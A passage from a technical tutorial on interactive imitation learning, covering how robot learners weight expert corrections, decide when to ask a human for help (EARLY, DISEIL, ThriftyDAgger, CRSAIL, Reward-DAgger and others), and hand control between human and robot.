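L = −(1/n) · Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ),

where n is the number of pairs and π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability the policy gives to the expert's action. Every pair counts equally, so 200 new corrections in a dataset of 10,000 pairs make up only 2% of the loss.

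Some methods therefore put *extra weight on corrections*. Each pair gets a weight wᵢ, and the loss becomes

L = −Σ wᵢ · log π(aᵢ | sᵢ) / Σ wᵢ.

With a weight of 10 for corrections and 1 for everything else, the 200 corrections make up 17% of the total weight. However, a mistaken correction also counts ten times as much.

A learner that estimates values needs another rule. Suppose it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the reward to expect after each action. Reward alone corrects the estimates only for actions that somebody has tried, so an untried action can keep a high estimate by accident and win over the expert's choice. A *margin loss* prevents this by ranking the expert's action a_E first:

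L_E = max over a of [Q(s, a) + M · 1(a ≠ a_E)] − Q(s, a_E).

The term 1(a ≠ a_E) is 0 for the expert's action and 1 for every other action. If M = 0.8, the expert says "left", and the estimates are 5.0 for left, 5.3 for right and 2.0 for close, the loss is (5.3 + 0.8) − 5.0 = 1.1. Training raises the estimate for left and lowers the one for right until left leads every other action by at least 0.8 and the loss is zero.

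In *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration*, Chen, Tangkaratt and colleagues added this loss, L_E, to the ordinary reward-based loss L_TD, giving L_TD + λL_E. The learner could still outperform its expert, because rewards continued to adjust the estimates. Each time the learner asked for help, the expert took over for five steps. On Lunar Lander, the hardest of four simulated tasks, one version of the learner needed a median of 47,500 steps to solve the task, compared with 402,500 for a learner given the same number of expert actions recorded in advance. The weight λ needs tuning, since the best value for the learner that used recordings was 1 on three tasks and 0.00001 on the fourth.

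A builder can also keep expert data in a *separate store* and draw a fixed share of every training batch from it. If the share is p, the loss is

L = p · (average loss on expert data) + (1 − p) · (average loss on the learner's own data).

The expert's influence then stays the same however much experience the learner collects, whereas the total influence of weighted corrections shrinks as other data accumulate.

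### EARLY and requests for whole episodes

*Give Me an Example Like This* (Hou, Hindriks and colleagues, 2024) introduces EARLY, a method that lets a reinforcement learner request complete demonstrations from starting positions it chooses. EARLY keeps the expert's steps in a separate store with p = ½ and trains on them as experience with rewards, without an extra loss to make the learner copy them.

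1. The learner runs one episode from a random start.
2. It computes the episode's uncertainty, u = average of |rₜ + Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)| over all steps.
3. It compares u with the values from the last 20 episodes. If u falls in the top part of that list, the learner makes a request.
4. The expert demonstrates the task from the starting position of the most uncertain episode in the list.
5. The learner trains on equal amounts of its own and the expert's data.

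The quantity in step 2 measures the mismatch between the learner's estimates from one step to the next. If the learner predicts 500 more points, takes a step that loses 1 point and then predicts 440 more, the mismatch is 61.

Hou and colleagues tested EARLY on three navigation tasks in which an agent moves across a flat map with obstacles. The agent loses 1,000 points for a collision, gains 1,000 for reaching the goal, and loses 1 for each step. In the easiest task, the goal is fixed and the start varies along a line. In the next, start and goal both vary along a line, and in the hardest they vary within two areas. The budget was 60 demonstrations, and a path-planning program acted as the expert.

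EARLY reached the expert's level on all three tasks. On the easiest, it did so in about 40,000 steps. I-ARLD, which requests short takeovers in uncertain states, took 80,000, and DDPG-LfD, which receives all its demonstrations in advance from random starts, took 97,000. Neither matched the expert on the harder tasks, and behaviour cloning solved none of the three.

Part of EARLY's lead over DDPG-LfD may come from the learning algorithm, since the two methods use different ones. The four comparisons did not include a version of EARLY with random starting positions, which would have isolated the value of choosing them. The timing of requests probably mattered less. The threshold in step 3 was the top 35% to 55%, and if about that share of episodes triggered requests, the budget would have run out after about 110 to 170 episodes.

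In a pilot study on the easiest task, 18 people each used a joystick to teach all three learners, giving 60 demonstrations or the same number of steps in short takeovers. With DDPG-LfD, they chose the starting positions themselves.

| Average over 18 people | EARLY | DDPG-LfD, own choice of starts | I-ARLD, short takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time, relative to EARLY | 1 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Rated mental demand | 4.56 | 9.06 | 8.33 |
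| Training steps, relative to EARLY | 1 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

All the differences from EARLY are statistically significant. Participants probably spent the extra time with DDPG-LfD deciding where to start. Half of them tried to spread their starts evenly, and only four looked for positions they considered critical. I-ARLD had to return to an earlier moment before each takeover so that the person could see the context, which helps explain why it took the most time for the same number of steps. The study was too small to show a significant difference in the other workload ratings, such as effort and frustration.

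The request is easy to fulfil on a simulated map, where a program can put the agent anywhere, but with a real arm someone has to arrange the scene and may not match the request exactly. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) used EARLY as a comparison in a 26-person study of how a robot's requests affect the way people teach.

### DISEIL and requests for a particular demonstration

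EARLY chooses its request from the starts of single episodes. A learner that often fails for one reason can therefore use most of its budget on that reason and leave rarer faults uncorrected. *DISEIL* (Khanal, A V and Rana, 2026) first groups the failures, then specifies a demonstration for one group.

DISEIL runs the current policy many times and marks each failed episode at the first step where the policy's loss stays high for several steps in a row. It describes that moment with six numbers, typically the object's position and orientation, the progress through the episode and the distance from gripper to object. A standard clustering program groups the failures by these numbers. DISEIL then considers the largest group and any group with at most one fewer failure. It picks the one with the most serious errors, after penalizing groups similar to those it has already corrected.

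A language model writes a request for the expert either to continue from the marked moment of one failure or to start from a new arrangement that lies between those of several failures. A program checks that the robot can reach the proposed start and that the policy doesn't already succeed from there. The expert then demonstrates, and the policy trains again from scratch.

The tests covered five simulated tasks: crossing a small grid with obstacles, pushing a T-shaped block into place, lifting a cube, wiping a surface and opening a door. Each task had one version in which the policy received exact positions and one in which it received images. The comparison methods were STAGGER, on the grid only, and five DAgger variants that differ in the signal they use to call the expert. Success rates after 20 new demonstrations, in per cent, were:

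| Task | Positions: before | Best other method | DISEIL | Images: before | Best other method | DISEIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 48.9 | 86.8 | 92.4 | 47.0 | 89.1 | 91.3 |
| Push-T | 46.2 | 94.1 | 96.1 | 43.3 | 89.0 | 92.6 |
| Lift | 67.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 66.4 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Wipe | 47.7 | 90.4 | 93.1 | 45.2 | 88.6 | 92.3 |
| Door | 56.8 | 93.2 | 96.6 | 43.1 | 84.2 | 88.6 |

The average lead is 2.8 points. In the three settings that Khanal and colleagues also tested with other budgets, the lead was 9.1 points after 10 demonstrations and 2.8 after 40. With a large budget, the other methods eventually reach every kind of failure too.

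Grouping accounted for most of the gain. Replacing it with a rule that always selects the single worst failure for correction lowered success by 4.4 points on average, leaving it no better than the best other method. Yet the policy's loss on the new demonstrations was as high as before, so each demonstration still differed just as much from what the policy had learned. The worst failures were presumably often alike. Replacing the language model's request with a typical failure from the chosen group lowered success by only 1.3 points, which makes this simpler version attractive.

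The results don't yet show that DISEIL saves human time. A person acted as the expert only on the grid, and the budget was a number of demonstrations, although a DISEIL demonstration may take longer because it may start earlier in the episode. Grouping also used exact object positions from the simulator, even when the policy received only images. A human expert would also have to return 20 times, because retraining and evaluation took 13 to 25 minutes per round on three of the robot settings, not including DISEIL's own computation.

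### Ten minutes of a technician's time

Suppose the cup-handling arm succeeds in 60% of its attempts. In 20% it misses the cup and doesn't try again, in 10% it opens the gripper too early, and in 10% it fails because the cup starts at the far edge of the table. The technician has ten minutes, and the costs are as follows:

- A label takes 2 seconds.
- A takeover takes 6 seconds to understand the scene and 4 seconds to steer 20 steps.
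- A demonstration takes 40 seconds for 200 steps and 20 seconds to put the cup back.

That is enough for 300 labels (300 state-action pairs), 60 takeovers (1,200 pairs) or 10 demonstrations (2,000 pairs). Steering at five steps a second is realistic, since *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) collected demonstrations at six steps a second. However, participants felt time pressure, and the agent kept sliding in its last direction whenever they missed a step.

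Assume that the learner needs 20 examples of a 20-step regrasp, 60 examples of the moment of release, and four complete runs from the far edge. Assume also that smaller amounts repair nothing, and that ordinary demonstrations never include a missed grasp. The time to repair each fault is then:

| Fault | Attempts spoiled | With labels | With takeovers | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
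| No second grasp | 20% | 800 s | 200 s | Not possible |
| Early release | 10% | 120 s | 600 s | 3,600 s |
| Cup at far edge | 10% | 1,600 s | 400 s | 240 s |

With labels alone, the technician can repair only the early release, and success rises to 70%. Success also reaches 70% with demonstrations alone. With takeovers alone, the technician can repair the other two faults in exactly ten minutes, and success reaches 90%. A mix of 20 takeovers, 60 labels and four demonstrations repairs all three faults in 9 minutes 20 seconds. It produces 1,260 state-action pairs, fewer than the 2,000 in ten demonstrations.

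The result depends heavily on how long each switch takes. If the technician needs 26 seconds to understand each scene before a takeover, 20 takeovers fill the ten minutes. The technician can then repair either the missed grasps or the other two faults, and reaches 80% either way.

Each of the invented faults suits one form of answer, which favours mixing the forms. Real faults overlap, and nobody knows in advance how many examples will fix one. But a builder can still sort recent failures by kind before calling the expert, and measure how long the expert takes to give a few answers of each form.

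### How training can waste a good answer

A label such as "open the gripper here" stays valid as long as the expert is consistent, but a training target that includes the learner's own estimates can go stale as those estimates change. Suppose a takeover ends with the cup in the gripper, which the learner values at 2 points because it has rarely got that far. If the system stores 2 as the target for regrasping, that target stays in the data even after the learner discovers that holding the cup is worth 8. The learner may then prefer another action that it values at 5. Storing the state, action, reward and next state avoids this problem by letting the system recompute the target from recent estimates at each use. A corrected search target in a chess program can go stale in the same way. Scores have a related problem, since a 7 for an early, clumsy attempt may not mean the same as a 7 a week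 later.

Expert data can also make up too little of each training batch when it is mixed with the learner's own. Sixty demonstrations of 50 steps make 3,000 pairs. If they share one store with 97,000 of the learner's steps, a random batch of 256 contains about eight expert pairs, whereas drawing half of each batch from expert data guarantees 128. Hou and colleagues used separate stores to keep expert data in steady supply. But a fixed share can be too high at the start. If the expert store holds only one takeover of 20 steps, a half share repeats each step about six times in every batch, and the learner may memorise those steps. A builder can start with a smaller share and raise it as the expert gives more answers.

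The learner can't reproduce some labels because its input lacks information the expert has. The technician may grip a full cup firmly and an empty one gently, while the camera shows the same image for both. If the policy outputs a grip force and trains on squared error, it will learn the average, which may crush the empty cup and drop the full one. A margin loss doesn't resolve two conflicting labels either. If the learner's estimates for the two actions differ by at most the margin M, the two losses always sum to 2M, so minimizing their sum doesn't favor either action.

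More labels of this kind cannot help, but a learner that asks wherever its loss is high will keep requesting them. Khanal and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in DISEIL, which cannot distinguish a behaviour that nobody has demonstrated from one that the policy has failed to learn. A simple check is to test the policy on the states it already has labels for. If it still gets them wrong after thorough training, the builder should examine the agent's sensors and network before asking the expert again.

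## Choosing the moments to ask

An expert's answer helps little in a state the learner has already mastered, but the learner has to decide whether to ask before it knows what the expert would say. In most query policies, a *signal* maps the current state to a number that should be high where an answer would help, and a rule compares that number with a threshold.

### Doubt about the next action

The cheapest signals use only the policy's own output. If the policy gives each action a probability, its *entropy* in state s is

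H(s) = −Σ π(a | s) · log π(a | s),

where the sum runs over all actions. Entropy is zero when one action has all the probability and highest when all actions are equally likely. The *margin* is the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest actions, and here a small value prompts a question. Both measure indecision. But a network can be very decisive in a state unlike anything in its training data. When the cloned learner on the slippery rail closed its empty gripper at position 5, its entropy was zero.

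*Ensemble disagreement* requires several copies of the policy, each trained on a different random sample of the data. The copies tend to agree where the data settle the right action and to differ where data are thin. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, use this signal for robots whose action is a list of d numbers, such as a movement along each axis:

Novelty(s) = (1/d) · Σⱼ Varₖ[πₖ(s)ⱼ].

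Here πₖ(s)ⱼ is the j-th number in the action that copy k proposes, and Varₖ is the variance across copies.

For discrete actions, Chen and colleagues use ten sets of value estimates, which come from ten output layers on one shared network. They convert each set into probabilities, with πₖ(a | s) proportional to exp Qₖ(s, a), and compute the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*:

U(s) = H(average of the πₖ) − average of the H(πₖ).

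Subtracting the second term removes the uncertainty within each copy and leaves the disagreement between copies. Suppose two copies value two actions at (1, 0) and (0, 1) in one state, and at (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.5) in another. The copies rank a different action first in both states, so a simple vote gives the same result in each. The divergence is 0.111 in the first state and only 0.001 in the second, where the choice hardly matters. That low value depends on the scale of the rewards, though. Multiplying every reward by 100 leaves the task unchanged but raises the divergence in the second state to 0.69, about the maximum for two copies.

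### Unfamiliar states and predicted disagreement

A learner can also decide when to ask by measuring how far its current state is from the states the expert has labelled. A common choice is s_K(x), the distance from state x to its K-th nearest neighbour among the labelled states. Having two equally good actions in a state does not raise this distance, because it depends only on the states and not on the learner's output.

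Distance does not identify familiar states where a small error matters a great deal. Hoque and colleagues give the example of a robot moving a fork close to a person's mouth, a position that may be well known. The builder also has to decide how many degrees of rotation count as much as a centimetre of movement. If distance is measured between raw camera images, a change in lighting can make a familiar place look new.

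SafeDAgger, from Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, predicts disagreement with the expert. It counts a state as unsafe if

‖π(s) − π\*(s)‖² > τ.

A state is unsafe if the squared difference between the learner's action and the expert's exceeds a threshold, τ. The program can check this directly on states the expert has labelled. A second network learns from those states to recognise unsafe ones without calling the expert. Zhang and Cho used τ = 0.0025 for a simulated car whose steering runs from −1 to 1, so a steering error above 0.05 was unsafe. About 22% of the initial examples exceeded that limit.

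During training, SafeDAgger let the expert drive whenever a second network predicted an unsafe state, and it added only those states to the training data. SafeDAgger and ordinary DAgger each added 70,000 examples over three rounds, but DAgger chose its examples at random from all the states it had visited. By the end, SafeDAgger's policy drove three unfamiliar tracks perfectly, while DAgger's improved more slowly. The expert's share of the driving in tests shrank from round to round, although τ, the threshold for calling a state unsafe, stayed the same.

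Predicted disagreement treats all disagreements alike, although some do more harm than others. A gripper crossing empty space can stray a few centimetres from the expert's path without harm, but the same deviation during a grasp may make it miss or drop the cup. The second network's predictions also have to stay accurate as the policy's errors change in every round.

### Doubt about the outcome

ThriftyDAgger adds an estimate of the chance of failure. Let Q_G(s, a) be the discounted probability of reaching the goal if the learner takes action a and then carries on alone. The risk is

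Risk(s) = 1 − Q_G(s, π(s)).

A network learns Q_G from recorded steps. Its target is 1 in a goal state and γ · Q_G(s′, π(s′)) in any other, where s′ is the next state and γ is a discount slightly below 1. Q_G can identify a familiar bottleneck where the learner often fails, but training it requires an automatic test for success. Its estimates are also unreliable in unfamiliar states, so ThriftyDAgger requests help when either novelty or risk is high.

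Because of the discount, a state can have a high risk just because the goal is far away. With γ = 0.99, a state 50 steps from certain success has a risk of 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.39. A builder should therefore compare the risks of states at a similar stage of the task.

Singi, He and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, use the variance of the return, meaning the total discounted reward still to come. Their method, HULA, learns the expected return Q and the expected squared return M, and computes

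Var(R) = M(s, a) − Q(s, a)².

If the learner earns 100 points half the time and nothing otherwise, Q = 50, M = 5,000 and the variance is 2,500. After each step with reward r, M moves towards

r² + 2γ · r · Q(s′, a′) + γ² · M(s′, a′),

where a′ is the best action in the next state. (The printed formula lacks the r in the middle term, apparently by mistake.) In a chess program, the spread of values within the search can serve as a similar signal.

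Return variance also rises when the outcome depends on chance. Singi and colleagues tested HULA in a "slippery world", a grid where the agent moved in its chosen direction with probability 0.45 and in a random direction otherwise. HULA asked for help near traps, which made sense because the expert's moves never slipped. But HULA asks only after training. During training, the agent would have learned nothing from an expert who told it to go left when it had already chosen left.

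### Uncertainty that an answer can reduce

A learner may be uncertain because it lacks knowledge, because the environment is random, or because several actions are equally good. More labels reduce only the first kind of uncertainty. Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025) point out in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* that disagreement between actions reflects all three, so it can stay high in regions that the data already cover well. If experts pass an obstacle on the left as often as on the right, copies of the learner that each output a single steering angle may keep choosing different sides no matter how many labels they receive.

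Four situations for the cup-handling arm show how the signals would typically respond:

| Situation | Entropy | Ensemble disagreement | Distance | Return variance | Would a label help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar handle | Often high | High | High | Often high | Yes |
| Two equally good grips | High | Low, if copies output probabilities | Low | Low | No |
| Wet cup that slips half the time under any grip | Low | Low | Low | High | No |
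| Familiar-looking cup that needs another grip | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes |

A builder can check which kind of uncertainty a signal measures by having the expert label some high-scoring states, retraining the policy, and computing the signal again in similar states. If the signal has hardly fallen, it is probably measuring chance or ties between equally good actions.

### Confident error

The last row of the table is a *confident error*, a wrong action in a state where every uncertainty signal is low. Suppose all fifty recordings show open cups, which the technician lifted by the rim. The next cup has a loose lid, so grasping it by the rim lifts only the lid. The camera image and gripper position closely match labelled states, so the distance is small. All copies of the policy learned from the same recordings, and they agree on grasping the rim. The predictor of disagreement has no example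 of this mistake, and every rim grasp in the recordings succeeded, so the estimated risk is low too.

Better thresholds do not help, because the signal lacks the necessary information. The learner needs another source of evidence, and the simplest is an occasional random question. In *ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanović and colleagues, 2025), a robot shows its planned action to a teacher, who approves or corrects it. In simulated pick-and-place tests, the robot asked whenever its uncertainty was high and on a random 20% of the other steps. When the robot's policy is retrained, recent failures where its uncertainty was low get the most weight.

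Having the expert check random states is a slow way to find rare errors. If 1% of the states below the threshold contain a confident error, the expert has to check 100 on average to find one. But random checks also measure how common such errors are. If 300 checks turn up no error, the rate is probably below 1%, since a rate of 1% would produce that result only 5% of the time.

Another source of evidence is a model that watches the task without looking at the policy. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, use a general-purpose network that estimates from camera images and a written instruction how much of a task is complete, on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot calls a person in either of two cases:

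- Over the last 75 steps, progress has fallen almost steadily and is at least 0.05 below its peak.
- Over the last 225 steps, progress shows no upward trend.

A dropped cup triggers the short window, and repeated missed grasps trigger the long one. With thresholds chosen for each of four simulated tasks, the method could classify runs as successes or failures with at least 96% balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures.

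Li and colleagues then used the same thresholds for four tasks on a real robot arm, with 20 test runs per task. After two rounds of corrections, Reward-DAgger raised average success from 49% to 64%, compared with 53% for ThriftyDAgger and 55% for Diff-DAgger, which uses the policy's own training loss as its signal. With only 80 runs per method, the ranking is uncertain. The methods differed more clearly in when they asked for help. ThriftyDAgger and Diff-DAgger often interrupted runs that were going well, especially in early rounds, while Reward-DAgger rarely did.

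A progress monitor reacts only after something has started to go wrong, which may be too late if the cup has already fallen. It can also make the same error as the learner. For example, a monitor that mistakes a rising lid for a rising cup would report progress.

### Setting the threshold

A threshold that works early in training may be useless later. As the policy improves, ensemble disagreement may shrink until the learner never asks for help, or value estimates may grow until it asks all the time. *LazyDAgger* (2021), a relative of SafeDAgger, starts from a threshold that marks about 20% of the initial data as unsafe and then adjusts it by hand, which requires another run of the experiment for each new value.

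The framework of Chen and colleagues, called ARLD (Active Reinforcement Learning with Demonstration), uses ranks instead. The learner keeps a list of its most recent uncertainty values and asks when the current value is high compared with them. Take a list of 500 values and a target of 5% as an illustration:

1. The learner computes its uncertainty in the current state.
2. It counts how many of the last 500 values are higher.
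3. If fewer than 25 are higher, it asks the expert. Otherwise it acts alone.
4. The new value enters the list and the oldest one leaves.

Using this rule doesn't require knowing the signal's scale. If all values double, the ranking soon settles and the learner again asks on about 5% of its decisions. Chen and colleagues tried targets of 5%, 10%, 30% and 50% and found that most performed similarly.

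They compared the rule with a learner that asked at every step until its budget ran out and one that asked at random. Besides the network with ten output layers, they tested a "noisy" network, which adds random noise to its last layer and uses the resulting variance in the value of its chosen action as the signal. The table gives each learner's median over 20 runs of the number of training steps, in thousands, needed to solve the task.

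| Network | When it asks | Cart-Pole | Acrobot | Mountain Car | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten outputs | Never | 8 | 57 | 210 | 260 |
| Ten outputs | Every step at first | 8 | 45 | 170 | 310 |
| Ten outputs | At random | 7.5 | 31 | 100 | 217.5 |
| Ten outputs | When uncertain | 7 | 25 | 85 | 205 |
| Noisy | Never | 13 | 114 | 190 | 355 |
| Noisy | Every step at first | 10 | 73 | 295 | 500 |
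| Noisy | At random | 10 | 55 | 170 | 160 |
| Noisy | When uncertain | 9.5 | 8 | 230 | 47.5 |

With ten outputs, asking the expert when uncertain beat asking at random on every task, but only by 6% to 19%. Random questions already provided most of the benefit. The noisy network gave much larger gains on Acrobot and Lunar Lander, but on Mountain Car it did worse than a learner with no expert.

The learners also surpassed their experts. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose partly trained programs as experts, and the score needed to solve each task was higher than the expert's average. On Lunar Lander, for example, the expert averaged 155 points and the learner needed 200.

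A percentile threshold fixes how often the learner asks, whether or not it needs help. Luijkx and colleagues instead let the builder set a target for a result such as *sensitivity*, the share of the robot's failures that a question would catch. Their program uses recent answers to fit a curve giving the probability of failure at each level of uncertainty. It then uses the curve to guess what happened in states where nobody checked, and picks the threshold that should catch the desired share of failures.

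The random questions count towards the target. If the program asks at random on 20% of the remaining steps, the threshold has to catch only 87.5% of failures to reach a sensitivity of 90%, because 0.875 + 0.2 · 0.125 = 0.9. In a test with handwritten digits, the program's sensitivity stayed close to every target from 10% to 90%. But if many failures are confident errors, the program can meet a high target only by asking at almost every step.

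### CRSAIL and labels after the episode

Firouzkouhi and colleagues' method, Conformalized Rejection Sampling for Active Imitation Learning (CRSAIL), combines the distance signal with a threshold that the learner sets once, before its first query.

1. The learner clones a set of expert recordings.
2. It runs the cloned policy for several episodes and computes s_K for each of the N states it visits. The expert labels nothing at this stage.
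3. It sorts the N distances and sets the threshold R to the m-th smallest, where m = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the builder chooses α.
4. The learner runs a whole episode alone.
5. The expert then labels the visited states whose s_K is above R.
6. The learner adds the labels to its data, retrains and returns to step 4 with the same R.

Step 3 uses *conformal prediction*, a way of setting thresholds from ranks. If N old distances and one new distance come from the same source in random order, the new one is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 ranks, so it is no larger than the m-th smallest old distance with probability at least m/(N + 1), which is at least 1 − α. With N = 999 and α = 0.93, m is 70, so the learner would ask in roughly 93% of such states.

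The share soon falls from this high level because the labelled states multiply and the improving policy spends more time near them, so fewer distances exceed R. Firouzkouhi and colleagues found that recalculating R during training largely removed this decline, because each new threshold marks about the same share of current states as unfamiliar. The assumption behind the probability also fails, both because the policy changes and because neighbouring states are similar. In practice, α can be adjusted to ask more or fewer questions, but it doesn't guarantee a particular number.

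The experiments used three tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo: balancing a double pendulum, pushing a cylinder to a target with a robot arm, and hopping on one leg. The experts were trained programs. Each method ran 25 times per task, with five sizes of initial dataset, and EnsembleDAgger, which asks when copies of the policy disagree, was among the comparisons. Averages over the dataset sizes give the number of labels each method used in total and before it first reached 95% of the expert's score:

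| Method | Pendulum: total | To expert level | Pusher: total | To expert level | Hopper: total | To expert level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 15,554 | 2,322 | 2,000 | 488 | 10,194 | 3,714 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 1,557 | 796 | 1,083 | 298 | 8,790 | 2,129 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 1,519 | 364 | 1,291 | 884 | 2,816 | 1,505 |
| CRSAIL | 545 | 252 | 565 | 219 | 3,738 | 2,338 |

The paper's headline saving of "up to 96%" compares the total labels used by CRSAIL and DAgger on the pendulum. DAgger kept labeling every state long after it had matched the expert, so the figure partly reflects labels collected after that point. Counting only the labels needed to reach expert level, CRSAIL used 89% fewer than DAgger on the pendulum, 55% fewer on Pusher and 37% fewer on Hopper. Compared with the earlier active method that used the fewest labels on each task, CRSAIL cut total labels by 65% on the pendulum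 and 48% on Pusher.

On Hopper, CRSAIL used a third more labels than ThriftyDAgger but reached expert level in more of its runs. The Hopper expert usually fell after a few hops, so the recordings mixed good positions with hopeless ones, which made being near a labelled state less informative. The experiments did not compare CRSAIL with asking at random, so they do not show how much the distance signal contributed.

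Labelling after the episode suits an expert who is not available all day, and the expert never has to take over a moving robot. But the expert also can't step in when the robot is about to drop the cup. The method can also request labels for near-duplicate states, since it compares every state in an episode with the data from before that episode. If the gripper spends 50 steps in one unfamiliar corner, the method may request labels for all 50. A builder could avoid this by adding each chosen state to the comparison set before considering the next.

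### Taking control and giving it back

When the expert takes over, the system also has to decide when the learner resumes. Suppose the estimated risk over eight steps is 0.48, 0.52, 0.49, 0.53, 0.47, 0.51, 0.30 and 0.20. With a single threshold of 0.5, the expert takes control three times, for one step each. If the expert takes over above 0.5 and gives control back only below 0.25, the expert takes control once, for six steps. Engineers call this *hysteresis*, and household thermostats use it to avoid switching the heating on and off every few seconds.

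ThriftyDAgger sets the risk thresholds for requesting help and for returning control to the robot, using the risks of states the robot has already visited. The builder chooses a target share of steps on which the robot may request help, such as 1%. The robot then requests help when its risk is in the top 1%, and regains control only when its risk is below the median and its proposed action is close to the person's. It also requests help when a state's novelty exceeds a separate 1% threshold. In one experiment, novelty triggered requests on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%, for a total of nearly twice the target.

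Hoque and colleagues estimate the burden on the person as

B = C · (L + I),

where C is the number of takeovers per episode, I is the average length of a takeover in steps, and L is the time lost in switching, also in steps. Their test was a simulated task in which a robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. The table gives the number of takeovers and human steps in successful training episodes. The burden assumes L = 30, which corresponds to the six seconds that the technician needed to understand a scene, at five steps a second.

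| Method | Takeovers | Steps per takeover | Human steps | Burden at L = 30 | Later success without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 5 | 19.8 | 137 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 9 | 13.2 | 57 | 48% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 50 | 43.6 | 70 | 73% |

LazyDAgger uses the same signal as SafeDAgger but has separate thresholds for giving the expert control and returning it to the agent, and it places less than half as much burden on the expert. ThriftyDAgger is less of a burden than SafeDAgger if each switch of control counts as more than about 8 steps of expert work, but it is less of a burden than LazyDAgger only if each switch counts as more than about 52.

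ThriftyDAgger's learner also received far more human steps, which may explain part of its higher success. But more data alone did not produce that success. A version that used only risk received 35.1 human steps per episode and succeeded in 49% of tests, no better than a version that used only novelty and received 7.8 steps.

Separate thresholds matter more when the supervisor has other work. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. In the same amount of time, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger, 5.1 with LazyDAgger and 3.0 with SafeDAgger. The participants also found the most matching cards with ThriftyDAgger, 33 pairs compared with 21 and 18 for the other two methods.

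### Learning when to ask from reward

A builder can avoid choosing a signal by letting reinforcement learning find the query policy. In the simplest version, Vandenhof's, asking is an extra action with a penalty. Singi and colleagues built such an agent to compare with HULA. It could plan ahead in ways HULA could not, and in one maze it took a dangerous shortcut because it could call for help there. But training it took about 70,000 calls to the expert, more than any person would answer. It also failed to learn the task with some budgets, perhaps because a large penalty for asking distorted the reward.

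Records of past episodes can replace most of those calls. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a query policy for an exploring robot on 134 recorded episodes, supplemented with simulated human help. The robot earns one point for each step that explores new ground and loses one for each step that doesn't. A call that leads to useful help earns at least six points, and a call followed by unhelpful guidance loses one. The network also learns to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much a person's help would achieve.

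In simulation, the learned policy explored more than a rule that applied fixed thresholds to the same two predictions. Jiang and colleagues also replayed 40 situations with and without help, and found that help added 7.7 square metres of exploration on average. Few studies measure the value of asking for help so directly. In an outdoor study, 20 people each supervised a four-legged robot for three ten-minute sessions while checking photographs of objects it had detected. With the learned policy, the robot explored 678 square metres and called for help 10.7 times on average, compared with 596 square metres and 17 calls when slow movement or lack of progress triggered the calls. Participants also rated their workload lower with the learned policy.

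These requests were made during use, when the agent benefits from help within seconds. In training, a label helps only after the policy has been retrained, and by then hundreds of other labels have changed the policy too. Learning a reward-based query policy would therefore require identifying which question produced the improvement. This makes the approach much harder to use during training, and in a single training run the learner might use more questions learning when to ask than it could save.

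### Spending the budget over time

Using the whole budget at the start is a poor plan because it is not yet clear where the learner will need help. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a learner that asked at every step until its budget ran out learned more slowly on most tasks than one that asked at random. On Lunar Lander, it was also slower than a learner without an expert.

ARLD's own rule may also have used up its budget early. On Lunar Lander it could request 3,000 expert steps over a run of 500,000, and each request used five of them. If the noisy network triggered requests on about 10% of its decisions, as it was set to do, the expert would have taken more than a third of the steps until the budget ran out, after about 8,400 steps. The rule chose well among early states, but it would have had no budget left for difficulties that appeared later.

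A builder can pace the questions by updating the target share at regular intervals:

target share = answers left / decisions left.

With 2,000 answers left for 40,000 decisions, the learner asks in the most uncertain 5% of states. If it asks less than planned for a while, this share rises. But under a percentile rule, the learner keeps asking in the top 5% of states even when it has mastered all of them. If the rule also requires a minimum level of uncertainty, the learner can save those answers. CRSAIL's fixed threshold has a similar effect, and it also allows a burst of questions when the arm first completes the grasp and has to wash the cup.

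The budget can also follow the expert's schedule. Hoque and colleagues suggest calling for help less often at night, when fewer people are available, and more often during training than after it. If a technician works mornings, the robot could practise familiar grasps in the afternoon and save attempts at new ones for the next morning.

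## Letting the human decide when to step in

A learner won't ask for help when it is confident in a wrong action, but a technician watching the arm can see it lift the lid without the cup and take over at once. Letting a person decide when to step in removes the need for a signal and a threshold to trigger requests, but that person has to watch the whole run.

### Taking over in HG-DAgger

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, designed their method around how people steer. In ordinary DAgger, a human driver either labels states while the learner steers, and so never feels the effect of their own steering, or shares control with the learner through a weighted coin toss at every step. People rely on feedback from the vehicle, and even a slight delay can make them overcorrect. HG-DAgger, short for Human-Gated DAgger, gives the driver uninterrupted control for as long as they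 want it:

1. The learner clones a set of expert recordings.
2. The learner drives while the expert watches.
3. When the expert sees the car getting into an unsafe state, they take over and steer it back to safety.
4. The system records states and actions only while the expert is steering.
5. The expert hands back control, and the learner drives on.
6. After several runs, the new pairs join the old data and the learner retrains.

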